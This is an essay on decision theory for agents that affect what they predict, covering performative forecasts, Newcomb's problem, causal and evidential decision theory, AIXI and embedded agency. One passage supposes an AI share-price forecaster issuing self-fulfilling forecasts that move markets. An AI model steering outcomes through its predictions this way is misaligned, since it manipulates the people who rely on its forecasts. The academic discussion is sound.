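# Decision theory for agents that affect what they predict

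## How a prediction can change what it predicts

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that forms beliefs and chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In the usual account, the agent estimates how likely the various states of the world are, then takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This works well as long as the estimate doesn't affect the world. Forecasting rain doesn't make rain more likely, but forecasting an election, share prices or traffic can change the outcome, because voters, investors and drivers read forecasts and react to them. A similar problem arises when other people or programs can foresee how an agent will decide and adjust to it in advance. In these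 cases the agent is part of the system it is trying to predict, and it is no longer obvious which beliefs would be correct or which choices would be good.

### A forecast of a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a small example with exact numbers. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, with so many customers withdrawing their money at once that the bank may fail. Readers use the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw. If the newspaper announces probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

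f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This f is the response function, which maps a prediction to the probabilities that hold once someone has made it. Over nearly the whole range, announcing a higher number raises the risk. If the newspaper announces 0.3, the true probability is 0.246. Printing a correction does not help, because announcing 0.246 moves the probability again, to about 0.195.

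Some numbers do stay put. The product in the formula is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, and at those values f(p) = p. Such a value is a fixed point, a prediction that is still accurate after the newspaper has made it. A newspaper that announces a 10% risk is therefore right, and so is one that announces 60% or 90%, although the depositors would presumably much prefer the first. Oesterheld and colleagues take fixed points as their standard of honesty, since a reader can rely on a forecast only if it lies close to the probability that it brings about. (A forecaster whose pay depends on its accuracy need not announce any of the three.)

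The fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 are attractive, meaning that f moves nearby predictions closer to them, while the one at 0.6 is repulsive, meaning that f moves nearby predictions further from it. Near a fixed point, applying f once multiplies a small error by roughly the slope of f at that point, which is 0.4 at 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. For example, announcing 0.12 produces a probability of 0.109, which reduces the gap to 0.1 from 0.02 to 0.009. Announcing 0.62 produces 0.624, which increases the gap to 0.6 from 0.02 to 0.024.

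Suppose that each morning the newspaper prints the probability produced by its last forecast, which is roughly what happens when engineers keep refitting a model to recent outcomes. If it starts at 0.5, it then prints 0.476, 0.446 and 0.410, and eventually falls to 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, it then prints 0.718, 0.738 and 0.759, and eventually rises to 0.9. A forecast of exactly 0.6 is as accurate as one of 0.1 or 0.9, but after even a tiny deviation from 0.6, later forecasts move further away from it.

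Oesterheld and colleagues built three fixed points into this example. Any response function without jumps has at least one, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* with a pencil and a square. The announced probability runs along the bottom of the square, the resulting probability runs up the side, and the two are equal on the diagonal. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve of f starts at the left edge on or above the diagonal and ends at the right edge on or below it. A pencil that draws the curve without leaving the paper must therefore touch the diagonal, and every point where it does is a fixed point. For the bank, the curve runs from f(0) = 0.081 to f(1) = 0.946. When a forecast covers more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

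The argument also covers self-defeating forecasts. Suppose alarming forecasts prompt the central bank to intervene, so that the risk after announcing p is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. Announcing 0.8 then lowers the risk to 0.32, and announcing 0.2 raises it to 0.68, but a forecast of 0.5 is still accurate because f(0.5) = 0.5.

If the outcome's response to the forecast has a jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose regulators guarantee all deposits as soon as the forecast reaches 0.5, and a run is certain otherwise. Then any number the newspaper prints will be wrong. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster that may choose its number at random can still make its forecasts match outcomes on average, however the outcomes respond. Here the newspaper could toss a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number just below it. Runs would then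 occur about half the time, as forecast, but the forecasts would not help anyone tell the days with a run from the days without one. Perdomo stresses that forecasts with this guarantee can be very poor.

Social scientists worried about this problem long before computer scientists did. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a public economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing what people do. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described a fictional bank that was solvent in 1932 but failed because its depositors believed a rumour that it would. He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which have no effect on its orbit. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, answered Morgenstern with the fixed-point argument that some public forecast will come true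 if the response to forecasts is continuous. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later narrowed this result, finding that in a model of a whole exchange economy a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

### Three channels of influence

The newspaper affects the bank only through its published forecast, which people read and respond to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give two everyday cases. A video site that expects a visitor to like a film displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service reports that a road is empty, drivers take that road and it fills up. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a more troubling case, an AI system that forecasts share prices for people who trade on its forecasts. If the system takes its own influence into account,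 it could forecast a fall in prices that comes true because traders respond by selling.

A forecast that an agent keeps private can also change the outcome by affecting what the agent does. A large depositor who privately expects a bank run and withdraws money makes the run more likely. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of a teacher who believes that a pupil has great ability and produces that ability by teaching the pupil better. Overlooking this effect leads to a well-known mistake, in which a student decides not to study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with this case and points out that studying raises the probability of passing.

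In the remaining channel, others predict what the agent will do and act on that prediction. Other depositors may know the large depositor as a nervous man and withdraw today because they expect him to withdraw tomorrow. He has published nothing and has not yet acted, so they are responding to their estimate of his policy, the rule that gives his action (or a probability for each action) for every history of observations. His action tomorrow cannot change what they did today, but the two are connected because his temperament influences both. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether he should consider that connection when deciding what to do, mostly by debating one puzzle.

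### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the following puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make.

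| | The opaque box holds the million | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Which choice has the higher expected value depends on what it means to suppose that one performs an act.

Conditioning on an act means updating on it like any other evidence, which includes updating beliefs about its causes. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. Its beliefs cover four cases: it takes one box and the opaque box holds a million (45%), it takes one box and the opaque box is empty (5%), it takes both and the opaque box holds a million (5%), or it takes both and the opaque box is empty (45%). To condition on taking one box, the agent discards the two cases in which it takes both and rescales the rest until they add up to 1. The probability of the million becomes 0.45/0.50, or 0.9,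 so taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. The same procedure for taking both gives 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Conditioning favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Intervening means setting the act from outside, so that it gives no evidence about its usual causes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a version of the puzzle in which the predictor scans the agent's brain the night before the choice. The state of the brain leads to both the prediction and the choice. An intervention cuts the link from brain to choice and leaves everything else as it was. The probability that the million is there therefore stays at what it was before the agent considered either act, which in this example is 50%. Taking one box then has an expected value of $500,000, and taking both has an expected value of $501,000. A different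 starting probability would shift both figures by the same amount, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more.

Most of the time the two procedures agree. Studying is evidence of passing because it helps to cause passing, so both lead to the same advice for the student. They differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar case, in which a coin of unknown bias lands heads, which is evidence for heads on the next toss but has no influence on it. In the bank-run example, if the newspaper's choice of number reveals nothing further about the bank, conditioning on an announcement and intervening to make it both give f(p). If the newspaper prints 0.9 only when its reporters have heard that the bank is in trouble, conditioning on that announcement also takes the bad news into account, while intervening does not.

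### Agents outside and inside their world

Intervening is straightforward for an agent that is separate from what it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates such an agent with Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Alexei is an outside agent, meaning one modelled as separate from its environment and connected to it only by actions and observations (Demski and Garrabrant write "dualistic", other authors "decoupled"). The best-known mathematical example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs every environment that a computer program could generate and picks the actions with the highest expected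 reward. AIXI is not computable, so it appears in none of the environments it considers.

The other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she models and is trying to improve. Others can therefore predict, copy or alter her. She has no clean boundary where actions go out and observations come in. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a full model of it, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Her choice of action is itself a fact about the world, and she has no function into which she can feed different actions to compare their results.

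Emmy has trouble with both ways of supposing an act. An intervention requires a line between the agent and everything else, and it is unclear where to draw that line if a second robot is running her exact program, since she could think of herself as moving one body or two. Conditioning fails if she is already certain that she will not do A. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, which in this case is 0/0, so she cannot say what doing A would lead to.

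*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the contrast using the mathematics of learning. An outside agent has beliefs about environments, which respond to its actions. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes that contain both the agent and its surroundings, so it has to predict its own actions as well as its observations. The part of its beliefs that predicts its actions is its self-model. Because a single set of beliefs covers the agent and its surroundings, what the agent learns about itself can change what it expects of the world. For example, if it finds itself cooperating, it has grounds to expect that agents built like it will cooperate in similar situations.

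The outside picture includes only the curve f and the newspaper's free choice of p. An embedded newspaper would also have to account for long-time readers who can guess tomorrow's number, or for a rival paper that uses the same forecasting software.

### Influence that an agent has to discover

So far, the agents have known what influence they have. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that their forecaster knows f. The 1954 results also require the forecaster to know a great deal. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know every equation governing the market, including how far the public will believe the forecast. A correct public forecast may therefore exist without anyone finding it.

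An agent that does not know how much it influences events has to treat that influence as uncertain. Suppose the newspaper has covered many similar banks and announced 0.1 every time, and runs followed in about one case in ten. That record fits the response function f and the hypothesis that one bank in ten suffers a run whatever the newspaper prints equally well. Another thousand announcements of 0.1 would not distinguish the two. Announcing 0.3 would begin to, since runs should then follow 24.6% of the time under f and 10% of the time under the other hypothesis. The newspaper can therefore learn whether its forecasts affect runs only by varying them, which means publishing a forecast it expects to be wrong and, if the influence is real, raising some bank's risk of a run.

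Perdomo finds the same difficulty in general form. When a forecaster's predictions match the outcomes they help to produce, the data look exactly as they would if the forecaster were very accurate but had no influence. People can misread events in the same way. Merton noted that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. Biggs makes this kind of misreading part of his definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy: the depositors do not see that their own withdrawals broke the bank. He thinks the strongest evidence for such prophecies comes from experiments that change only a belief. In a well-known school study, researchers picked pupils at random, told their teachers that these pupils had unusually high potential, and compared them with their classmates at the end of the year.

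When an agent's results depend on what others expect it to do, the agent may learn little about how a different habit would have paid off by changing its behaviour once. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor goes by an agent's past record, and that the agent has always taken both boxes and found the opaque box empty nearly every time. If it now takes only the opaque box, it will probably find nothing again, because the predictor expected it to take both.

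### Views of how such an agent should decide

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent treats its act as an intervention and chooses the act with the best expected effects. Philosophers usually contrast this with evidential decision theory (EDT), under which the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing that act. Another approach asks the agent to look for beliefs, including beliefs about its own choice, that stay true once it holds them. Others have the agent choose a policy instead of a single act, knowing that the world may anticipate the policy and respond to it before the agent acts. The last view concerns forecasters, and holds that they should predict without using their predictions to steer what happens.

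## Treating one's own act as an intervention from outside

Causal decision theory starts from the idea that an act can change what comes after it but not what is already settled. An agent considering an act should therefore not revise its opinion of anything the act cannot affect.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, state the rule for a case in which a hidden state s influences both the agent's action a and the outcome e. CDT picks the action for which the sum of P(e | do(a)) × u(e) over all outcomes is highest, where

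P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s).

Here u(e) is the utility of outcome e, and do(a) marks action a as an intervention. P(e | s, a) is the probability of e given state s and action a. P(s) is the probability the agent gave s before considering any action, and Σₛ sums over all possible states. EDT differs only in using P(s | a) in place of P(s).

Suppose that 20 of every 100 banks the newspaper covers are in serious trouble and will suffer a run whatever it prints. The other 80 are sound and respond to forecasts according to f. Reporters usually know which banks are which. So far the newspaper has printed 0.9 for 18 of the troubled banks and 2 of the sound ones, and 0.1 for the rest. Tonight the editor must choose between the two numbers without having heard from the reporters. Conditioning on that record puts the chance of a run at 99% if the paper prints 0.9 and about 12% if it prints 0.1.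 Treating the choice as an intervention leaves the chance of trouble at 20% either way, so the chances of a run become 92% and 28%. The second pair is right for tonight, because printing a reassuring number does not help a bank that is already in trouble.

(The rule does not require the editor to be accurate. For a bank known to be sound, an editor who cared only about preventing runs would print a number close to zero, which brings the risk down to about 8% and is false.)

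Everitt and colleagues illustrate the same point with a parasite that makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. An agent is handed a kitten. Petting it is pleasant but is also evidence of having the parasite, so EDT advises against it. CDT recommends petting the kitten, since doing so has no effect on whether the agent is infected. An evidentialist can answer that if infected people are more likely to pet kittens, petting one is evidence of infection even though it doesn't cause it. A causal theorist can accept this and still hold that such evidence is no reason to choose one act over another.

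Philosophers often write the rule as a sum over "dependency hypotheses" (e.g. Joyce 2009, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*). Each hypothesis is one way the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does. For the newspaper, one hypothesis is the response function f, and another is that one bank in ten suffers a run regardless of the forecast. An agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true needs a way to find out.

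### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI extends the causal rule to a whole lifetime of acting and learning. At each step t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. Its beliefs are a weighted mixture of possible environments, which Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write as

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σᵢ wᵢ νᵢ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

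Each νᵢ is one candidate environment, and νᵢ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) is the probability that it produces those percepts when it receives those actions. The weight wᵢ is the initial credence in that environment. In one version, a program l bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler environments start with more of it. The weighted sum, ξ, is the probability AIXI assigns to the percepts.

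The actions to the right of the double bar are inputs to which AIXI assigns no probabilities, whereas an ordinary bar is followed by something the agent has learned and updates on. When a percept arrives, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave the percept, then rescales the weights.

To choose, AIXI plans up to some last step m:

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

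The formula is easiest to read from right to left. For every possible history before step m, AIXI finds the final action with the highest expected reward. It then steps back to m − 1 and finds the best action there, given what it would do at m, and so on back to the present. Each Σ averages over the possible next percepts, each max represents a later choice, and argmax returns the best current action. Everitt and colleagues found that CDT has only this one natural extension to many steps, while EDT has two, depending on whether the agent updates on its next action or on its entire policy.

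### How such an agent learns that it has influence

Suppose an agent has a switch and sees a light. Hypothesis A is that the light is on half the time whatever the agent does. Hypothesis B is that the light follows the switch 90% of the time. The agent starts with even odds and sets the switch at random. The light matches the switch with probability 0.9 under B and 0.5 under A, so each match multiplies the odds in favour of B by 1.8. Five matches in a row multiply them by 1.8⁵, or about 18.9, which raises the probability of B from 50% to about 95%. A mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which cancels almost three matches. If B is true, the agent will need about eight trials on average to reach 95%.

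Setting the switch at random lets the agent test whether the switch controls the light. An agent that always leaves the switch on can't establish its influence, just as a newspaper that always announces 0.1 can't. If the agent flips the switch every evening at dusk, a timer might be controlling the light instead. A coin toss has no connection with timers or anything else that might control the light, so if the light keeps following the coin, the switch is the only good explanation left.

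The newspaper can learn about f in the same way, but more slowly and with a risk of causing runs. If it prints 0.3 for banks that would otherwise get 0.1, each run multiplies the odds in favour of f by 2.46, and each bank without a run multiplies them by 0.84. If f is true, getting from even odds to 95% probability takes roughly 33 such forecasts, which would cause about five additional runs. An agent that plans by expected reward may well decide that learning about f is not worth the additional runs, and then it may never find out whether f is true.

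### Taking one's own act as evidence

The best argument for not treating one's own actions as evidence comes from machine learning. A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict what comes next in recorded data. If the data show experts at work, one can build an agent that uses the model to predict the expert's next action and then performs it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains why this can fail even when the model predicts perfectly.

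One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model has observed an expert who knew where the prize was and opened the right box 90% of the time. (The expert is always right in the original version, but the argument is the same.) Now the model has to choose without any information about where the prize is. It predicts that the expert would open either box with probability 50%, draws at random, and gets box 1. It then adds "box 1" to its record and conditions on it as if the expert had made the choice. Since the expert opened box 1 in 90% of the cases where the prize was there and in 10% of the others, the model now assigns a 90% probability to the prize being in box 1. If it had drawn box 2, it would have assigned 90% to that box instead. The true probability is still 50%, which is what the model would get if it treated its choice as an intervention. Ortega and colleagues call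 this error self-delusion.

The error compounds over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, of which the best paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert chose the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that conditions on its own choices therefore multiplies the odds that the arm it chose is the best, rather than any given other arm, by six. A pull without a payout should divide those odds by three, but the net effect is still to double them, so the model becomes more confident in an arm even when it loses. In three runs of twenty rounds, the conditioning model settled early on a wrong arm in one, mostly pulled another wrong arm in the second, and happened to find the best arm in the third. The model that treated its choices as interventions tried more arms and was mostly pulling the best one by the end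 of all three runs. Six runs illustrate the pattern more than they test it, but the arithmetic explains why it occurs.

The problem disappears if the model has access to what the expert saw, because then the choice adds no information about the state. It is also small when the observations reveal most of what is hidden, but otherwise it can be serious. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) examines the same problem and concludes that a model that can predict a capable expert usually does not make a comparably capable agent.

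This argument is a strong objection to agents that treat their own outputs as more data from the expert, but a much weaker one to careful use of EDT. The 90% version has the same probabilities as Newcomb's problem (45%, 5%, 5% and 45%), but in the box case the correlation comes from the expert, whose choice depended on where the prize was. The model's choice came from a random draw, so a model with this information about itself could condition on its choice and still arrive at 50%. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90% of the time about people in the agent's own position, so an evidentialist can fairly say that the correlation applies to the agent.

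To treat its act as an intervention, an agent must know what causes what. A list of past choices and results might look the same whether the prize was placed before or after the model picked a box, but only in the second case could picking box 1 determine where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues show how to train a model to treat its actions as interventions. The model acts, and then an expert who knows the hidden state reveals what the right action would have been. They regarded learning this from recordings alone as a harder problem that was still open.

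### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own act

AIXI assigns no probability to its own next action. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that no agent should do so while deliberating. Levi's slogan for this claim is that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. If the strong thesis is true, leaving actions out of the agent's beliefs is more than a simplification.

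The main argument for it concerns bets, and assumes that a person's credence, or degree of belief, can be measured by their betting rate. If a bet pays $200 when an event happens, and a woman is equally willing to buy or sell it for $90, her betting rate is 90/200 and her credence in the event is 45%.

Now suppose she is deciding whether to withdraw her savings from the bank, and leaving them there is worth $4 more to her. Someone offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she withdraws. If she takes it and withdraws, she gains $5, which leaves her $1 better off than if she had refused the bet and left the money alone. Another bet costs $4 and pays $6. The ratio of price to payment is the same, but a gain of $2 does not make up for the $4, so she refuses. Because her willingness to bet depends on the gain and not on the ratio, Spohn concluded that she has no betting rate for withdrawing,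 and therefore no credence that she will. Rabinowicz objects that this assumes she is certain that she will withdraw once she has taken the bet. She could be certain only if she were sure of acting rationally, and then she would give one of her options a probability of 1, which even the weak thesis forbids.

Levi's version uses a bet that she will take the better option, leaving the money in. Suppose the bet costs $10 and pays $10 if she does. She loses nothing by taking the bet and leaving the money in, so she should be willing to pay the full stake. That makes her betting rate, and so her credence, 100%. But Levi holds that what an agent is certain not to do is not an option for it. Withdrawing would then no longer be an option for her, and principles of rational choice would never have a worse option to rule out. To avoid that result, he denies that she has the credence.

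Rabinowicz answered that being willing to do two things together is different from being willing to do one of them. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but he won't be ready to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that such doubt cannot arise here, because the woman controls both the bet and the withdrawal and can choose them together. If she can't, he argued, she is not deliberating. He added that the argument holds only if credences and betting rates coincide.

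Given that assumption, Levi seems to have the stronger argument. Rabinowicz grants that a deliberating agent has no ordinary betting rates for its options, because the offer of a bet changes what the agent is likely to do. But he rejects the assumption, and he seems right to, because an agent could have a credence that bets fail to measure, just as water has a temperature even when the thermometer heats it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that much of the disagreement is about words. In Frank Ramsey's theory of 1926, a credence is only a disposition to choose some gambles over others, and a bet on one's present choice only adds a prize to one of the options. Someone who means more than that by "credence" can allow credences about present acts.

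Spohn has a simpler argument too, that such credences are useless: the agent will take the option it likes best, however probable that option is. Rabinowicz replies that an agent can save time by not thinking hard about options it is unlikely to take. Credences about one's act can also explain why some decisions waver, when leaning towards an option is evidence that the other would be better. (Whether a choice should survive the news that one is about to make it is the subject of the next section.)

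In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) quotes Spohn's remark that probably anyone would find credences about one's own options absurd, and replies, "I don't." If at noon someone thinks it 50% likely that she will order red wine tonight, the strong thesis implies that she loses this credence when she opens the menu, although she has learned nothing. She could not even judge that she is more likely to order wine than a shot of petrol. If she expects her twin to choose as she does, she can have no credence about the twin's choice either.

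The spreading follows from the rules of probability. Suppose Newcomb's agent thinks the million is there with probability 0.9 if it takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both. If it also gives the million an overall probability of 0.7, then its probability of taking one box must be (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 75%. So an agent that may not assign a probability to its own choice may not have all three of the other probabilities. Levi accepts this, and concludes that Newcomb's problem as usually described is not a proper decision problem. He counts the restriction against CDT as well as Jeffrey's version of EDT, since the P(s) in the causal rule is one of the forbidden probabilities. A causal theorist doesn't need P(s) in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever its value. The nervous depositor does need it, because whether he should withdraw depends on how likely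 the others are to withdraw, and their behaviour is correlated with his.

Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, defends CDT by allowing an agent to have credences about its own acts while leaving it free to ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. He argues that an agent's beliefs about what it is about to do are so closely tied to the causes of the act that the agent can create new evidence, which outweighs any earlier correlation between its acts and the state of the world. This suits the causal view better than Levi's ban on such credences, because the agent can still form expectations about twins, depositors and predictors.

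### A causal argument for taking one box

In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21.3% favoured taking one. Spohn had favoured taking both since 1976. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he switched to taking one box while keeping causal decision theory (CDT). He switched because the standard explanation for why people who take both boxes end up poorer, that the game rewards irrationality, had come to sound self-pitying to him.

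Spohn's argument separates the decision from the act. He starts with Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which a scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of misery and no lasting harm. A brain scan checks the intention, and the money does not depend on the drinking. At noon there is no reason left to drink, and someone who foresees this can't sincerely intend to drink. Spohn replies that the choice the scientist asked for takes place before midnight. A real decision at that point causes both the scan result and the drinking, and by causal standards it is worth making, since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of misery.

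He treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the predictor responds to the agent's decision, then the decision causes both the prediction and the act. Intervening on the decision gives an expected $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, the same figures as conditioning on the act. The philosopher Ellery Eells had instead drawn a causal diagram in which an earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision. In that case, changing the decision doesn't change the prediction, and the agent should take both boxes. So what a causal theorist should do depends on where the predictor got its information, which the usual version of the problem doesn't specify.

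The difficulty is timing, because the agent in the story starts to deliberate only after someone has filled the boxes. Spohn suggests that the agent may have been committed to one box all along, simply by being rational, and discovers this by reflecting, just as people have believed for years that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. If the agent was already committed, it is hard to see what it is still choosing. The argument works much better for an agent that can settle how it will decide before anyone predicts its choice.

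### Being predicted, copied or altered

Everitt and colleagues consider it accurate to picture a chess program as an outside agent. That picture does not fit employees whose employers judge how far to trust them, and it is even less accurate for a program whose source code others can read.

AIXI can handle some of these cases. Suppose it plays Newcomb's game many times and learns what was in the opaque box only after choosing. Its mixture contains an environment in which taking one box produces the million, and if AIXI varies its choices, that environment gains weight just as hypothesis B did for the light. AIXI would then take one box, correctly expecting the million despite being wrong about the mechanism. This doesn't work when AIXI observes the response before it acts, because every environment in the mixture produces the percept eₜ from the actions up to step t and no later ones. If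 other depositors withdraw on Monday because they expect the nervous man to withdraw on Tuesday, an agent like AIXI in his place could trace Monday's withdrawals to things he did earlier, but not to what he is disposed to do next.

Copies raise a similar problem. If a rival newspaper installs the same forecasting software and gives it the same data, both papers will print the same number tonight. The software could predict this match on the first evening, given the information that the two programs are identical. An outside agent's hypotheses do not include its own program, so it would have to learn the match over many evenings. Wyeth and Hutter examine joint AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, but this creates other difficulties.

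An outside agent also cannot foresee being altered. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Each max in the planning formula stands for a choice that AIXI expects to make itself, by the same rule it uses today. Its plans therefore cannot allow for the possibility that the newspaper's owners will respond to an embarrassing forecast tonight by retraining the software that makes tomorrow's.

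## Choosing among beliefs that stay true once held

An agent learns something about itself when it decides, and this can change how good the choice looks. In 1983 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, proposed that a rational choice should be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is sure it will make it.

Jeffrey used the test to defend EDT against the complaint that it takes only one box in Newcomb's problem. He distinguished deciding from acting, since an agent may fail to carry out its decision. The predictor foresees decisions with 90% accuracy. If the agent has firmly decided to take only the opaque box, the million is there with probability 0.9, even if the agent's hand slips and it takes both boxes. Taking one box is then worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000, so the decision fails the test. If the agent has decided to take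 both, the million is there with probability 0.1. Taking one box is then worth $100,000 and taking both is worth $101,000, so only the decision to take both is ratifiable.

In some problems no option passes this test. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2008) gives an example from the philosopher Andy Egan, in which Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. A world without them is worth 10 to him, his own death is worth −100, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press. The chance that he is one is 90% if he presses and zero if he doesn't.

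By the causal rule, pressing is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so Johnny decides to press. Once he is sure he will press, he puts the chance that he is a psychopath at 90%, and the value of pressing falls to −89. If he then becomes sure he won't press, the value rises to 10. Arntzenius has no strong intuition about what Johnny should do, but it bothers him that a causal theorist in this position regrets every decision before carrying it out.

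### Deliberating until the beliefs settle

Arntzenius's remedy comes from Brian Skyrms, who in 1990 described deliberation as a gradual process. Johnny calculates the expected utility of each act from his present credences. He doesn't become certain of the better act, but raises his credence in it a little. Because pressing is a sign of being a psychopath, this also changes his credence that he is one, so he calculates again. He repeats these steps until his credences no longer move. That happens when pressing and not pressing are both worth 0, which requires a 1/11 (9.1%) chance that he is a psychopath and so a credence of about 10.1% that he will press. (Arntzenius prints slightly lower figures, which don't quite balance the two acts.)

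The agent repeats the calculation because it gains evidence as it deliberates. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* quotes Joyce's principle that one should act on an assessment of one's options only if it uses all the freely available evidence about what they are likely to cause. Johnny's inclination to press is freely available evidence of this kind.

Arntzenius shows that there are always some credences the process leaves unchanged if there are finitely many acts and states and small changes in the credences lead to small changes in the revised credences. The revision is then a continuous map from credences to credences, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, as it does for forecasts.

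There may be several such points. Suppose the nervous depositor gets $100 if he withdraws. If he stays, he gets $110 if the bank survives and $60 if there is a run. His deposit is too small to affect the bank, but other depositors have much the same temperament, so he puts the chance of a run at 10% if he stays and 60% if he withdraws. Staying is better as long as the chance of a run is below 20%, which requires his credence that he will withdraw to be below 20%. If that credence starts at 10%, deliberation makes him increasingly confident that he will stay, and he ends with an expected $105. If it starts at 30%, he ends up withdrawing and gets $100.

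Arntzenius adds that an ideally rational agent is always in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats. For the depositor, that means staying. This seems an awkward addition to a causal theory, because his staying does nothing to keep the others calm. The equilibrium is worth $105 partly because his staying is evidence that they are calm.

The same process can lead to the Nash equilibria of standard game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing theirs alone. Skyrms showed that deliberation leads to exactly these equilibria if the players treat one another as part of the environment, start with the same credences, regard one another's acts as uncorrelated, and know how everyone revises their credences. Arntzenius admits that these are strong assumptions.

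### Death in Damascus

Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* treats another story as the classic example of an unstable decision. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that they have an appointment the next day. Death has already predicted whether the man will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and has arranged to wait in that city. The man can stay or travel, and he survives only if Death is in the other city. Suppose Death's predictions are never wrong.

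Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Since Death predicts perfectly, p is also his credence that Death will be waiting there. If he treats each act as an intervention, the expected utilities are

U(Aleppo) = 1 − p and U(Damascus) = p.

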